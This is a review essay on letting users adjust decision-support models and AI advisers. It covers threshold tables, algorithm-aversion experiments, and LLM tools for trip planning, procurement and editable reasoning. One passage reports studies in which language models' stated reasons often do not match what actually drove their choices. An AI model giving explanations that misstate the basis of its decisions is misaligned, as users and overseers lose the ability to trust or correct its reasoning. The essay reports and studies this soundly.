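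The person who adjusts a model does not have to be the one who makes the decision. Little writes that in marketing, the main hands-on users were analysts who answered managers' questions. A doctor with ten minutes per patient has no time to retune coefficients, but a hospital committee could choose a threshold once a year. Lack of skill is also a weaker objection to letting users adjust priority weights than to letting them adjust learned parameters, since students learned to adjust the weights in ValueCharts within an hour.

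### Fixing the facts and opening the priorities

A designer can avoid many of these difficulties by locking the factual estimates and letting users change the priorities within tested limits. For a risk model, the designer could fix the coefficients and offer a choice of three thresholds. The table shows what a doctor might see, with invented results for 1,000 test patients, 100 of whom are ill.

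| Threshold | A miss is as bad as | Ill patients found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 false alarms | 85 | 175 |
| 20% | 4 false alarms | 70 | 90 |
| 30% | 2.3 false alarms | 60 | 60 |

Lowering the risk threshold from 20% to 10% finds 15 more ill patients and causes 85 more false alarms, or about 5.7 for each extra patient found. This is worthwhile for a doctor who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss, but not for one who would accept only four. Neither doctor needs to understand log-odds, and the company has to test only three settings instead of thousands. The hospital still has to decide who may choose the setting, because two patients with the same risk could otherwise receive different treatment.

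The planner's weights are harder to limit in this way, because no past outcomes could show whether 0.4 is the right weight for the environment. The limits would have to come from somewhere else, such as the law or a city council vote.

This design works badly when the locked facts are wrong, as they were for patients with asthma. Suppose b's true coefficient at one hospital is 1. The patient with a = 0 and b = 1 then has a risk of 27%, but the tool shows 18% and recommends no treatment at the 20% threshold. If the doctor lowers the threshold to 18%, this patient will be treated, but so will patients with b = 0 whose risk is correctly estimated at 18% or 19%, too low to justify treatment. She can override the recommendation for him, but the tool will give the next patient like him the same wrong estimate. To fix the error permanently, someone has to check the records, correct the model and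 test it again, as the manufacturer does in the ventilator example.

Tested limits can also go out of date. The FDA warns in its draft that changes in the systems that supply a model's inputs can affect its performance without users noticing. The 20% threshold might then find far fewer than 70 of every 100 ill patients. If the estimates are no longer well calibrated, the threshold also stops reflecting the doctor's view that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

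Some of a user's priorities affect the recommendations only if the user can change the factual part of the model. The credit analyst in the FairSight example removed account status because she wanted a fairer ranking. If the model had been locked and she could move only a single threshold, she could have lengthened or shortened the list of applicants but not reordered it.

Developers also build in a priority when they choose what the model predicts. The pneumonia model estimates the risk of death, so it doesn't directly measure the risk of surviving with lasting lung damage. A doctor who cares about both can lower the threshold, but the tool will still rank her patients by their risk of dying.

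## Does control make people use the advice and decide better?

Organisations that give people control over a tool usually hope that people will use it more and make more accurate decisions. One can happen without the other. People may use a tool more but make its advice less accurate by changing it, or they may refuse a tool that would have helped them.

Much of the research on control began as an attempt to overcome algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many avoided the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. Nearly every forecasting model makes mistakes that its users eventually notice, so this would be a problem for almost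 any tool.

### Small changes to a forecast

The same three researchers then tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants used nine facts about each of a set of real American high-school students to estimate the student's percentile on a maths test. A statistical model had made estimates from the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

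The first study had 288 participants in a university laboratory, and the second had 816 online. Before making 20 estimates, most participants had to choose whether to rely on the model or only on themselves. The researchers randomly varied how far those who chose the model could change its estimates.

| What people could change if they chose the model | Chose it, study 1 | Chose it, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
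| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Every estimate, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every estimate, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every estimate, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Ten of the 20 estimates, by any amount | 73% | – |

Another group in the first study saw all the model's estimates and could use them as they liked, without having to choose.

In both studies, the people who could change nothing also made larger errors on average than each of the other groups. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the larger errors to how many people in that group had turned the model down, not to a lack of forecasting skill.

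All of these changes overrode single estimates, and participants could not change the weight the model gave to any of the nine facts. The studies are therefore direct evidence about control over outputs but only suggestive evidence about control over parameters.

The second study also raises an awkward possibility. People were about as willing to use the model when they could move its estimates by two percentiles as when they could move them by ten. Those with the two-percentile limit changed the estimates by only 1.33 percentiles on average, which could have altered the average error by at most 1.33, for a model that was off by 17.5. This is close to a placebo. A company could probably win acceptance for a tool by adding a control that does almost nothing, so a rise in use is poor evidence that people have gained any real influence. (No group had a control that did nothing at all, so the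 studies don't show whether a complete placebo would work as well.)

The effect also occurs with human advice. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people the model's estimates and others the estimates of an earlier participant. The option to change each estimate by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the human from 21% to 41%. People seem reluctant to commit in advance to any advice they can't change.

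The third study, with 818 people online, looked at what happens after people use the model and see its errors. In the first round of ten estimates, nobody could reject the model. Half the participants had to use its estimates unchanged, a quarter could change them by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. The two groups with some control were equally satisfied, and both were more satisfied than the group without it.

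Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to make changes, 30% chose to use the model's estimates unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. So having control in the first round made some people more willing to give it up. But the people without control had made no estimates of their own in that round and had received no feedback on how well they could do the task, which may have left them overconfident.

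### More use or better judgment?

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the basic experiment with a different task and a model that people could inspect. The 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The model was a GAM with a curve for each input, like the hospital models in GAM Changer. Its predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average.

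The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three levels of control and one of two levels of transparency. People could change none of the model's predictions, change each one by up to 50 bicycles, or change them freely. Half saw the model's curves before they started. As in the earlier studies, people with no control or limited control had to decide at the outset whether to use the model. If they declined, they never saw its predictions.

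Of the people who could adjust the predictions by up to 50, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not adjust them. The table shows the average errors, measured in bicycles.

| | Saw the curves | Did not see the curves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could change nothing | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Could change predictions by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Could change predictions freely | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

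Both groups with control did significantly better than the group without it. The difference between limited and free changes was not significant.

It would be natural to conclude that people improved the predictions, but the numbers suggest otherwise. In the group that could change nothing, 47 of the 92 people used the model. If their average error was the model's usual 80, the other 45 must have been off by about 179 to bring the group's average to 128.3. In the group with limited changes, 65 people used the model and 23 did not. Suppose that the 65 had left every prediction alone and the 23 had been off by 179. The group's average would have been

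(65 × 80 + 23 × 179) / 88 ≈ 106

The actual figure was 109.5. So the extra use of the model is enough to explain the whole improvement, and the changes people made may have slightly reduced accuracy. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the model's usual error held for these predictions and that the people attracted by the control were as good at forecasting as the rest.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let M be the model's average error and H the average error of people who work without it. Let u₀ be the share of people who use the model when they can't change it, u₁ the share who use it when they can, and a the average error that their changes add. Control makes the group more accurate when

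(u₁ − u₀) × (H − M) > u₁ × a

The left side is the gain from wider use, and the right side is the loss from bad changes. In the bicycle experiment, the left side is about 0.23 × 99, or 23 bicycles. Control would have done harm only if people's changes had added more than 30 bicycles to the average error.

The margin was much smaller in the student task. In the second round of the third study, people who had chosen to use the model unchanged were off by 18.20 percentiles, and those who had chosen to rely only on themselves were off by 24.50. If control raises use from 47% to 71%, as in the second study, it improves overall accuracy only if people's changes add less than about 2.1 percentiles of error. People who chose to change the estimates freely were off by 20.25, or 2.05 more than those who used the model unchanged, while those who chose changes of up to ten percentiles were off by 17.90.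 People selected their own methods, so this isn't a clean comparison. But the researchers randomly assigned whether the second-round options included limited or free changes, and the people offered limited changes did significantly better.

A limit works because it restricts how much people's adjustments can add to the error. If nobody can move an estimate by more than two percentiles, the average error can rise from 17.5 to 19.5 at most, still well below 24.5. With a limit of ten, it could in theory reach 27.5. Simmons makes this argument in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, where he says that people make algorithms worse when they adjust them. On this view, giving people control is a concession made to get them to accept the algorithm.

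Limiting the number of forecasts people can change is less reliable. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. When people could change ten of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, 77% used it, compared with 47% when they could change none. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people made large changes to the forecasts they could alter, and those who could change ten forecasts but still rejected the model were particularly poor forecasters.

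### When people have to use the advice anyway

When staff can't opt out of a tool, as in many workplaces, u₀ and u₁ are both 1, so the left side of the condition is zero and any error that people add makes the group less accurate. Participants couldn't opt out in the first round of the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, and those who had to use the model unchanged made significantly smaller errors than those who could change its estimates freely.

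Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found the same in an experiment with 292 people, most of them students in Zurich. They used the American student task again, but participants chose between the model's estimates and another person's, and could not work alone. The researchers picked estimates that differed by at most two percentiles and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate on average.

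In one group, choosing the model meant accepting its estimates unchanged, and people chose it 66% of the time. In the other group, people could change the model's estimates as much as they liked. They chose the model 73% of the time and were more confident in the estimates they submitted. But their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the first group, a small but statistically significant difference.

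This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. Participants in the Zurich study received advice of the same quality whichever source they chose, so a stronger preference for the model could not improve accuracy. Only the changes could affect accuracy, and they reduced it.

People also changed the least accurate estimates slightly less often, and by less, than the others. Sele and Chugunova classed an estimate as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Participants changed 60% of these estimates and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved the estimates with large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. This is worrying if human reviewers are expected to catch a model's serious errors.

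But the participants had no good way to spot the large errors, because they saw the same nine facts as the model and received no feedback. A model makes its largest errors on students whose results are unusual for their profile, and the profile doesn't show which students these are. The experiment is a fair test of review by people who know no more than the model. It may also overstate how often reviewers intervene at work. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, whereas *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that users of RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time.

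People who have relevant information that the model lacks can improve its forecast. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a model predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, but you should ignore it if you know that the person has just broken a leg. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews research on whether business forecasters have such knowledge and use it well. In one study of five companies, managers' forecasts accounted for about a quarter of the variation that the statistical models had left unexplained. At a British pharmaceutical company, large downward adjustments made sales forecasts more accurate, while upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them less accurate on average.

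A tight limit prevents the most valuable corrections along with the worst ones. Suppose the bicycle model predicts 300 rentals for an hour when a flood will close the roads. With a limit of 50, someone who knows about the flood can lower the prediction only to 250. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that their limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. Feddersen mentions an alternative to capping the size of changes. When people had to request an adjustment explicitly or give a reason for it, they made fewer harmful changes and still made the beneficial ones.

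### Seeing the reasoning without being able to change it

Two experiments provide no clear evidence that people use a model more when they can see how it works. This matters for control because people would need it less if inspection alone led them to use good advice and reject bad advice. In the bicycle experiment, 63.9% of the people who saw the model's curves chose to use it, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, but the difference is not significant. Bohlen and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, interpretable model than a complex one whose workings they could not see.

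The bicycle experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of transparency. By a standard calculation, its data are compatible with transparency changing use by anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18, and with the ability to make changes raising use by 9 to 37 points. The ranges overlap, so the experiment is much better evidence that control increases use than that transparency doesn't. People who saw the curves made slightly smaller errors at every level of control, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably testing for an effect this small would take 1,289 participants.

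How participants saw the curves may also matter. They saw them once, before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model. A temperature curve shows how the model works in general, but the user still has to work out why it predicts 240 bicycles for a particular rainy Tuesday.

A written argument for each recommendation can have a stronger effect, though not always a good one. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people received advice from a language model while deciding which job applicants to hire. For the first 20 applicants, the participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for how well the applicant's personality fitted the job, which affected the right answer more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told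 them that the AI did not have this rating.

Participants made their own decision about each applicant, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning from the AI.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 applicants | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
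| Agreed with the AI, next 20 applicants | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two halves (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people who saw only two ratings, but less accurate than people who saw all three. It was therefore sensible to agree with the AI in the first half, when participants saw two ratings, but they should often have overruled it in the second half, when they saw the third. Participants who had read the AI's reasoning overruled the AI less often in the second half and gained less accuracy from the third rating. The length of the reasoning made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the AI.

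The smaller gain is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because reading the reasoning had already slightly improved accuracy in the first half, which left those participants less room to gain. The agreement figures for the second half are stronger evidence. People followed the AI more often when they could read its argument, even though they knew it was missing an important fact.

These participants could override the AI but could not give it the missing personality rating, so each of them had to combine that rating with the AI's recommendation mentally, 20 times. A tool that accepted the rating as an input and let them set its weight could have combined the two for them. Chen and colleagues suggest testing systems that let users raise something the AI has not considered, but their experiment did not include one. The experiment with editable concepts did not test this either, because people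 corrected what the model had misread and did not add information it lacked.

### Control over the model itself

Only a few experiments have let people change how a model computes its forecasts. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compare two kinds of control. "Outcome control" lets people influence how the model's predictions enter the final decision, as in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. "Process control" lets them influence how the model is trained, in this study by choosing the training algorithm or the input factors. Choosing the input factors produces a different model, unlike what-if analysis.

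In studies on two online platforms, Cheng and Chouldechova found that people were less averse to the model when they could choose the algorithm, but not when they could choose the inputs. People who had both outcome control and process control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one of them. The studies only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, a workshop version of the paper, also discusses how hard it is to replicate such experiments with people recruited online.

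Choosing the algorithm had the larger effect, which is odd because most people know more about the inputs. FairSight's users spent most of their time on the inputs, and many of the healthcare workers in the diabetes study improved their models through them. The kind of control that makes people more willing to use a model may therefore differ from the kind that lets them improve it. Cheng and Chouldechova's finding concerns willingness, so it doesn't show whether either choice led to better predictions.

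Research on business forecasting is more encouraging. Feddersen cites Lawrence and colleagues (2002) and Petropoulos and colleagues (2018) as evidence that people who can select a forecasting model and set its parameters may be more satisfied and make fewer changes to the forecasts afterwards. That could improve accuracy, since many such changes make the forecasts worse. People didn't always select the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst.

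How much this skill is worth depends on the alternative. Suppose three models have average errors of 10, 12 and 20. Someone who avoids the worst and picks at random between the other two will have an average error of 11, compared with 14 for picking at random from all three. If the company can test the models on past sales and install the best one, its error will be 10. The person's judgment is more valuable when past sales are a poor guide, for example after a competitor has closed.

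Feddersen's own experiment comes closest to a test of parameter control. Participants acted as product managers and approved 14-day sales forecasts for three food products, using real data from Walmart. The forecasts came from Prophet, a program that adds together a general sales level, a yearly pattern, a weekly pattern and the effects of special events. For one product on Memorial Day, a Monday at the end of May, the calculation was

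72 − 28.4 − 16.5 + 43.1 ≈ 70

The 72 is the general level, the end of May subtracts 28.4, Mondays subtract 16.5, and the holiday adds 43.1.

All three versions of the software let people drag the forecast for any single day up or down. The first version gave no explanation, the second displayed the components, and the third also let people edit the level and the yearly and weekly patterns. In the third version, changing the Monday effect from −16.5 to −6.5 would raise both Mondays in the forecast by 10, while dragging a single Monday up by 10 would leave the other unchanged.

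The results come from 230 people, recruited online and screened for jobs in management or sales, or plans to work in them.

| | No explanation | Components visible | Components editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that people changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Size of the changes | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Error compared with the model's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Spread of that error (standard deviation) | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
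| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

The size of the changes is given as a fraction of the change needed to make the forecast perfect. An error of 1.07 means the final forecast's error was 7% larger than the model's.

On average, all three groups made the forecasts slightly worse, and the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. The group with editable components left more forecasts alone, but some of the changes they made were extreme. Four of the five largest changes in the experiment were this group's edits to components. Component edits can be this large because one careless stroke on the weekly pattern or the sales level moves many days at once.

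This group was also significantly less satisfied than the group with no explanation, which was the most satisfied of the three, and it reported understanding the model less than the other two groups did. Dietvorst and colleagues did find that control makes people more satisfied, but they compared some control with none, whereas everyone in Feddersen's experiment could already change the forecasts. Feddersen's result suggests, like Cheng and Chouldechova's for people with both kinds of control, that control over the model adds little to willingness or satisfaction once people can override its output.

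The experiment was a hard test for parameter control, as Feddersen acknowledges. Participants had no information beyond the sales history, so they had little chance of beating the model. They could earn up to a dollar for each forecast they improved and lost nothing for making one worse, which encouraged risky changes. Many who saw the components wrote that they wanted more time, experience or explanation. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the simplest version paid best per hour and may have attracted the most experienced online workers. For one product, though, the model's forecast was visibly too low, and participants' changes improved it considerably.

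So the best direct evidence on parameters comes from beginners who had nothing to add to the model, and it shows that powerful controls are risky for them. We can infer little from it about a physician who knows why asthmatic patients survived, or a buyer who knows that a supplier has gone bankrupt. A better test would give experienced staff some information that the model lacks, let half of them correct the model and the other half only its forecasts, and measure the errors on later cases that nobody had edited. If correcting the model is worthwhile, it should reduce those errors.

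All these experiments also used tasks with a true answer, such as a test result or a number of bicycles. There is no true answer for a city planner's priority weights, so the finding that people make forecasts worse by changing them is not a reason to stop the planner from setting her own weights. An experiment on priorities would have to test whether people's choices match what they care about, for example by checking whether they still stand by a choice after seeing what they gave up.

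## Can plain-language instructions take the place of sliders?

A city planner who works with a language model can type "cost matters less" instead of moving a slider. Her message doesn't change the model's parameters, the learned numbers it uses to calculate which text is likely to come next. The message becomes part of the text on which the answer depends, along with her question and the description of the projects. So she has changed an input, although she meant to change a priority. The change lasts as long as the sentence stays in the conversation, or in standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation.

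Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, does change the parameters. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers picked weights and fine-tuned language models on choices that followed them, for example between flats. They then checked from the models' later choices that the models had learned the weights. *One for All* (2025) reports that prompt design and fine-tuning raised accuracy on multi-criteria evaluations from about 55% to 75% and finally to about 95%. But fine-tuning takes examples and computing time, so the planner can't do it between two questions at a meeting.

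Her sentence also doesn't specify how much less cost should matter, or which criteria should gain the weight it loses. Suppose she starts with weights of 0.5 for congestion relief, 0.3 for low cost and 0.2 for low environmental harm, and wants to cut the weight on cost to 0.1. If the other two criteria share the freed weight in proportion, the highway still leads by 0.69 to 0.64. If all of it goes to the environment, public transport leads by 0.67 to 0.59. A tool with sliders has a fixed rule for redistributing the weight. If a language model answers directly, she gets a recommendation but can't look up which reading of her sentence it reflects.

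Some developers have a language model translate a person's words into numbers for an ordinary solver. Others have the model suggest criteria for the person to weigh, or let the person edit the model's written reasoning.

### Turning words into a problem for a solver

Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, built a trip planner that works as follows:

1. The user names a city and describes what she likes. GPT-4 suggests sights, with reasons, and she picks the ones she wants to consider.
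2. She sets a time limit and describes the trip, for example that she wants to learn about history and prefers short visits.
3. GPT-4 gives each sight a preference score from 0 to 10 and a visiting time. Google Maps supplies the walking times.
4. A solver finds the route with the highest total score, minus a small penalty for time, that fits the limit and returns to the starting point.
5. She looks at the route, changes her description if she wants to, and runs the solver again.

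The solver works from scores that GPT-4 sets, not from the traveler's own words. Suppose she has three hours left. A museum with a score of 9 would take all three, while a market and a tower, with scores of 4 each, would take an hour and a half each. The solver picks the museum, by 9 to 8. If she adds that she would rather see everyday life, and GPT-4 lowers the museum's score to 7, the solver picks the market and the tower. Her words did adjust the priorities in the solver's objective, but GPT-4 determined the size of the adjustment.

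Twelve people each planned three trips, two with versions of LAPPI and one with ordinary tools such as Google Maps and ChatGPT. They found LAPPI easier and more efficient, and had more confidence in its plans. Their ratings of how well the plans reflected their preferences did not differ significantly, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Kuroki and colleagues also had GPT-4 try the same 24 numerical problems as the solver.

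| | LAPPI | Ordinary tools | GPT-4 as the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans within the time limit | 24 of 24 | 8 of 12 | 23 of 24 |
| Average number of sights | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Average total preference score | 37.7 | – | 27.9 |

GPT-4 nearly always kept to the time limit, but its routes scored much lower, which is a good reason to leave the optimisation to a solver. The comparison is weak evidence of whether LAPPI understood what users wanted, because GPT-4 had assigned the preference scores.

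LAPPI's solver, like the one for delivery routes, accepts only certain kinds of request. A user may type that she wants an early lunch, but the formula doesn't include mealtimes. Kuroki and colleagues point out that users usually don't know which requests the solver can handle, and a text box doesn't show them.

### Finding criteria for the person to weigh

*CritLens* uses a language model at an earlier stage, to suggest criteria a buyer might consider. In one example, a procurement manager needs printers for a remote team. The language model proposes four to six main criteria and divides each into narrower ones. It also compares the criteria in pairs ("running costs are three times as important as scanning"), and the system turns these comparisons into starting weights. The manager can adjust the weights by dragging them, and the system ranks the printers by weighted sum.

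The system also groups passages from customer reviews by topic and shows which topics the criteria miss. The manager noticed a cluster of complaints about clogged printheads and added printhead reliability as a criterion, which moved the second-placed printer to first. After 13 rounds of changes, the criteria covered 68% of review passages, up from 59%. In another example, a professor choosing a hotel in Paris deleted four criteria, including meeting facilities, because no review mentioned them.

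The language model's starting weights need checking. If price is three times as important as speed, and speed is twice as important as size, then price should be six times as important as size. Only 67 of 117 sets of comparisons (57.3%) met the usual standard for this kind of consistency. The software repaired all the others with small changes, but the buyer may still disagree with the repaired comparisons, because a repair only makes them consistent with one another.

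Eight students tried the system and rated its weight controls and its links to the evidence highly, at up to 4.75 out of 5. The study did not compare the system with another tool, and one participant thought a chat would be quicker for small purchases. Sliders also cannot fix how the system scores a hotel's breakfast. It averages the overall star ratings of reviews that mention breakfast, so a guest who loved the hotel but hated the breakfast raises the score. Giving breakfast more weight could therefore lead a user to a hotel with a worse breakfast.

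### Editing the reasoning

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that lets people edit this text. When the user asks a question, DeepSeek-R1, one such model, starts to write its reasoning. A second language model arranges the text as a tree of topics and marks the points that depend on the user's circumstances, such as her holiday budget. Hippo asks her about these points and pauses until she replies or skips the question. She can also add, rewrite, delete or regenerate branches. Hippo then puts the edited text back where DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning, and the model continues from it to write an answer.

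Sixteen people used Hippo and a simpler version of it that showed the reasoning as plain, editable text. They asked about dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but refuse help. With Hippo, they felt more confident about their decision and rated their control over the reasoning higher (5.75 out of 7, against 4.19 with plain text). Their satisfaction with the answer was not significantly higher (6.06 against 5.50).

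Since people could edit the reasoning in both versions, Hippo's advantage must come from its layout and its questions. With plain text, only four people added their own experiences or opinions, and one didn't know where to start. Even with Hippo, people rarely edited anything unless prompted.

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) divides the reasoning into parts such as the goal, the assumptions and the implications. If the user switches off an assumption, the system leaves it out when generating the next part. But it still uses sliders to compare the options, with weights from 1 to 10 and a weighted sum. Thirteen people wrote rationales for decisions with Criticality and with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who didn't know which tool a person had used preferred the rationales written with Criticality. That preference could be due to the sliders, the editable reasoning or the links to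 evidence.

In ExtendAI, the language model comments on the person's reasoning instead. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 21 people who managed a simulated portfolio of investment funds. Each person wrote down some planned trades and the reasons for them, and the model inserted comments, for example about funds that overlapped. The same people also used an assistant that recommended trades at the press of a button.

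With ExtendAI, 23% of trades were not in people's written plans, while 45% of trades with the other assistant followed a recommendation. These figures measure different things, and some people might have changed their plans without ExtendAI's comments. Ten participants preferred ExtendAI and 11 preferred the recommendations, which took about half as long to use (9 minutes against 17). ExtendAI doesn't let people control how a model weighs the options, but they keep control by weighing the options themselves.

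### Does a stated priority have the stated effect?

These user studies mostly measured people's impressions and the quality of their plans. To test whether an instruction works, a researcher would have to change one priority by a known amount and hold everything else fixed. The recommendations should then move in the right direction by a consistent amount, and the other priorities should not change.

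A single decision is not enough for this test. If the planner halves the weight of cost and keeps the other two weights in proportion, the highway still wins by about 0.05, so a language model that ignored her instruction would give the same answer as one that followed it. The researcher needs a few hundred choices between pairs of options, and can then find the weights that fit them best. In the usual method, the probability of choosing A over B is

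1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)), where U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is an option's value on one criterion, and each β shows how strongly that criterion affected the choices. After the instruction "give cost half the weight", the ratio of the cost β to the congestion β should halve, while the ratio of the environment β to the congestion β should stay the same. The researcher would repeat the test with different wording and with the options in reverse order.

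Reusens, Goethals and colleagues come close to this test in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026). They had three language models choose a hotel room for a guest from each of 240 pairs. Dividing a feature's β by the size of the β for price gives the feature's value in money. The table shows the implied value of access to the hotel's club, in Hong Kong dollars per night.

| | No information about the guest | Business traveller | Student on a budget |
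|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | 9,746 | −190 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 12,730 | 160 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 849 | 92,562 | No value: always chose the cheapest room |

In an earlier study of real hotel guests, business travellers valued the club at 513 dollars and leisure travellers at 411.

All the values moved in the right direction, but by erratic amounts. The rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 dollars, a difference of at most 1,600, so a value of 9,746 or 92,562 means that price hardly counted. According to the prompt, the company was paying for everything and wanted the guest to be comfortable, so ignoring price is a defensible reading. Expressing a priority in words is still risky, because a description meant to shift a trade-off can eliminate it.

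Examples of the guest's past choices were less reliable. After one clear example of a guest choosing the cheaper room, GPT-4o's values rose for every feature except the minibar. Three such examples generally lowered the values for all three language models.

Details unrelated to the guest's priorities also affected the results. When Reusens and colleagues removed the explanation that the club offers breakfast and evening cocktails, the club's value with Llama fell from 1,874 to 864 dollars. Some of that drop is reasonable because breakfast has value, but the effect of room order is harder to justify. The coefficients from the first run imply that being listed first was worth about 960 dollars a night with Llama, though only about 100 with Gemini.

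None of these prompts asked for a change of a known size. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested such requests for rewriting texts, such as making a text "slightly" or "much" more formal. The language models often missed the requested amount and also changed qualities that the request didn't mention. Newer and larger models came closer to the requested amount but had almost as many side effects. If the same happens with decisions, telling a language model that cost matters less could also change how much it favours the environment.

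Asking a language model how much weight to give each criterion may be safer than asking it to choose between options. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had language models play the roles of people in a health service. When the models rated the importance of waiting times, idle time and overtime at a clinic, the ratings varied sensibly with the role and the clinic's conditions. When they chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department, the choices depended largely on which plan appeared first. Knowing the plans' waiting times and opening hours improved predictions of the choices in only two of six combinations of model and role.

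The ratings and choices concerned different problems, so the comparison is imperfect, and Boresta and colleagues did not check the ratings against those of real patients or staff. But order effects are a particular threat to tools in which the language model picks the winner. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) describes one such tool, which runs a tournament between small batches of options. It also describes an alternative in which the language model proposes weights and an algorithm applies them to every option.

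Even meaningless labels can affect a language model's choice. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) had models choose among arbitrary codes such as "ZK" and "MP", where no answer was wrong, and found significantly uneven choices in 743 of 1,053 conditions. A strong stated priority may well outweigh this kind of bias, but the bias could change a decision as close as the planner's.

### Does edited reasoning determine the answer?

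The evidence on this is indirect. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) used a language model's choices to infer which attribute had driven each decision, then compared it with the attribute given in the model's stated reason. The two matched only about 57% of the time. Where they differed, intervening on the inferred attribute changed the choice more often than intervening on the stated one. A user who edits the stated reason may therefore be editing an attribute that didn't drive the decision.

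Edits in Hippo may have more influence than this suggests, because the model generates its answer from text that includes them. One participant told Hippo that the friend in a dilemma tended to "gaslight", and the answer included advice on handling that. A new fact can therefore affect the answer, but a changed priority may not have as clear an effect. A researcher could test the effect of a changed priority by replacing "cost is the main concern" with "environmental harm is the main concern", generating the answer many times, and comparing the results with those of an edit that only rewords the sentence. Pang and colleagues did not run such a test, and Chang and colleagues warn that a language model's written reasoning does not faithfully represent how it reaches its answer.

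### Words compared with weights

Plain-language instructions are not always easier to use. LAPPI's participants found it easier to describe a trip than to plan one with ordinary tools, but some of ExtendAI's users struggled to put their strategy into words, though one of them thought words were sometimes the better way to capture a complex strategy. The planner, for example, can write that she would accept more traffic but not the loss of a particular wood. No set of weights in a simple weighted sum can express that condition.

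Sliders can help people who don't know what to ask for. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that finds the main ways a language model's drafts vary and offers a slider for each. Moving a slider changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing, but not its parameters or the prompt. Sixteen writers reported less effort than with prompts alone, and 15 disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes. The benefit may not carry over to planning decisions, which are harder to judge at a glance than style.

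Weights are more precise, which matters when a decision is close. "The environment matters a bit more" could mean a weight of 0.25 or 0.30. With the other two weights in their original ratio, the highway scores highest at 0.25 and public transport at 0.30. But a precise number can still misstate what someone wants. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examines why the priorities people state may be only weakly linked to the AI answers they rate highly. Its possible explanations include that people have limited insight into themselves and that their priorities change with the request. Both would affect sliders too.

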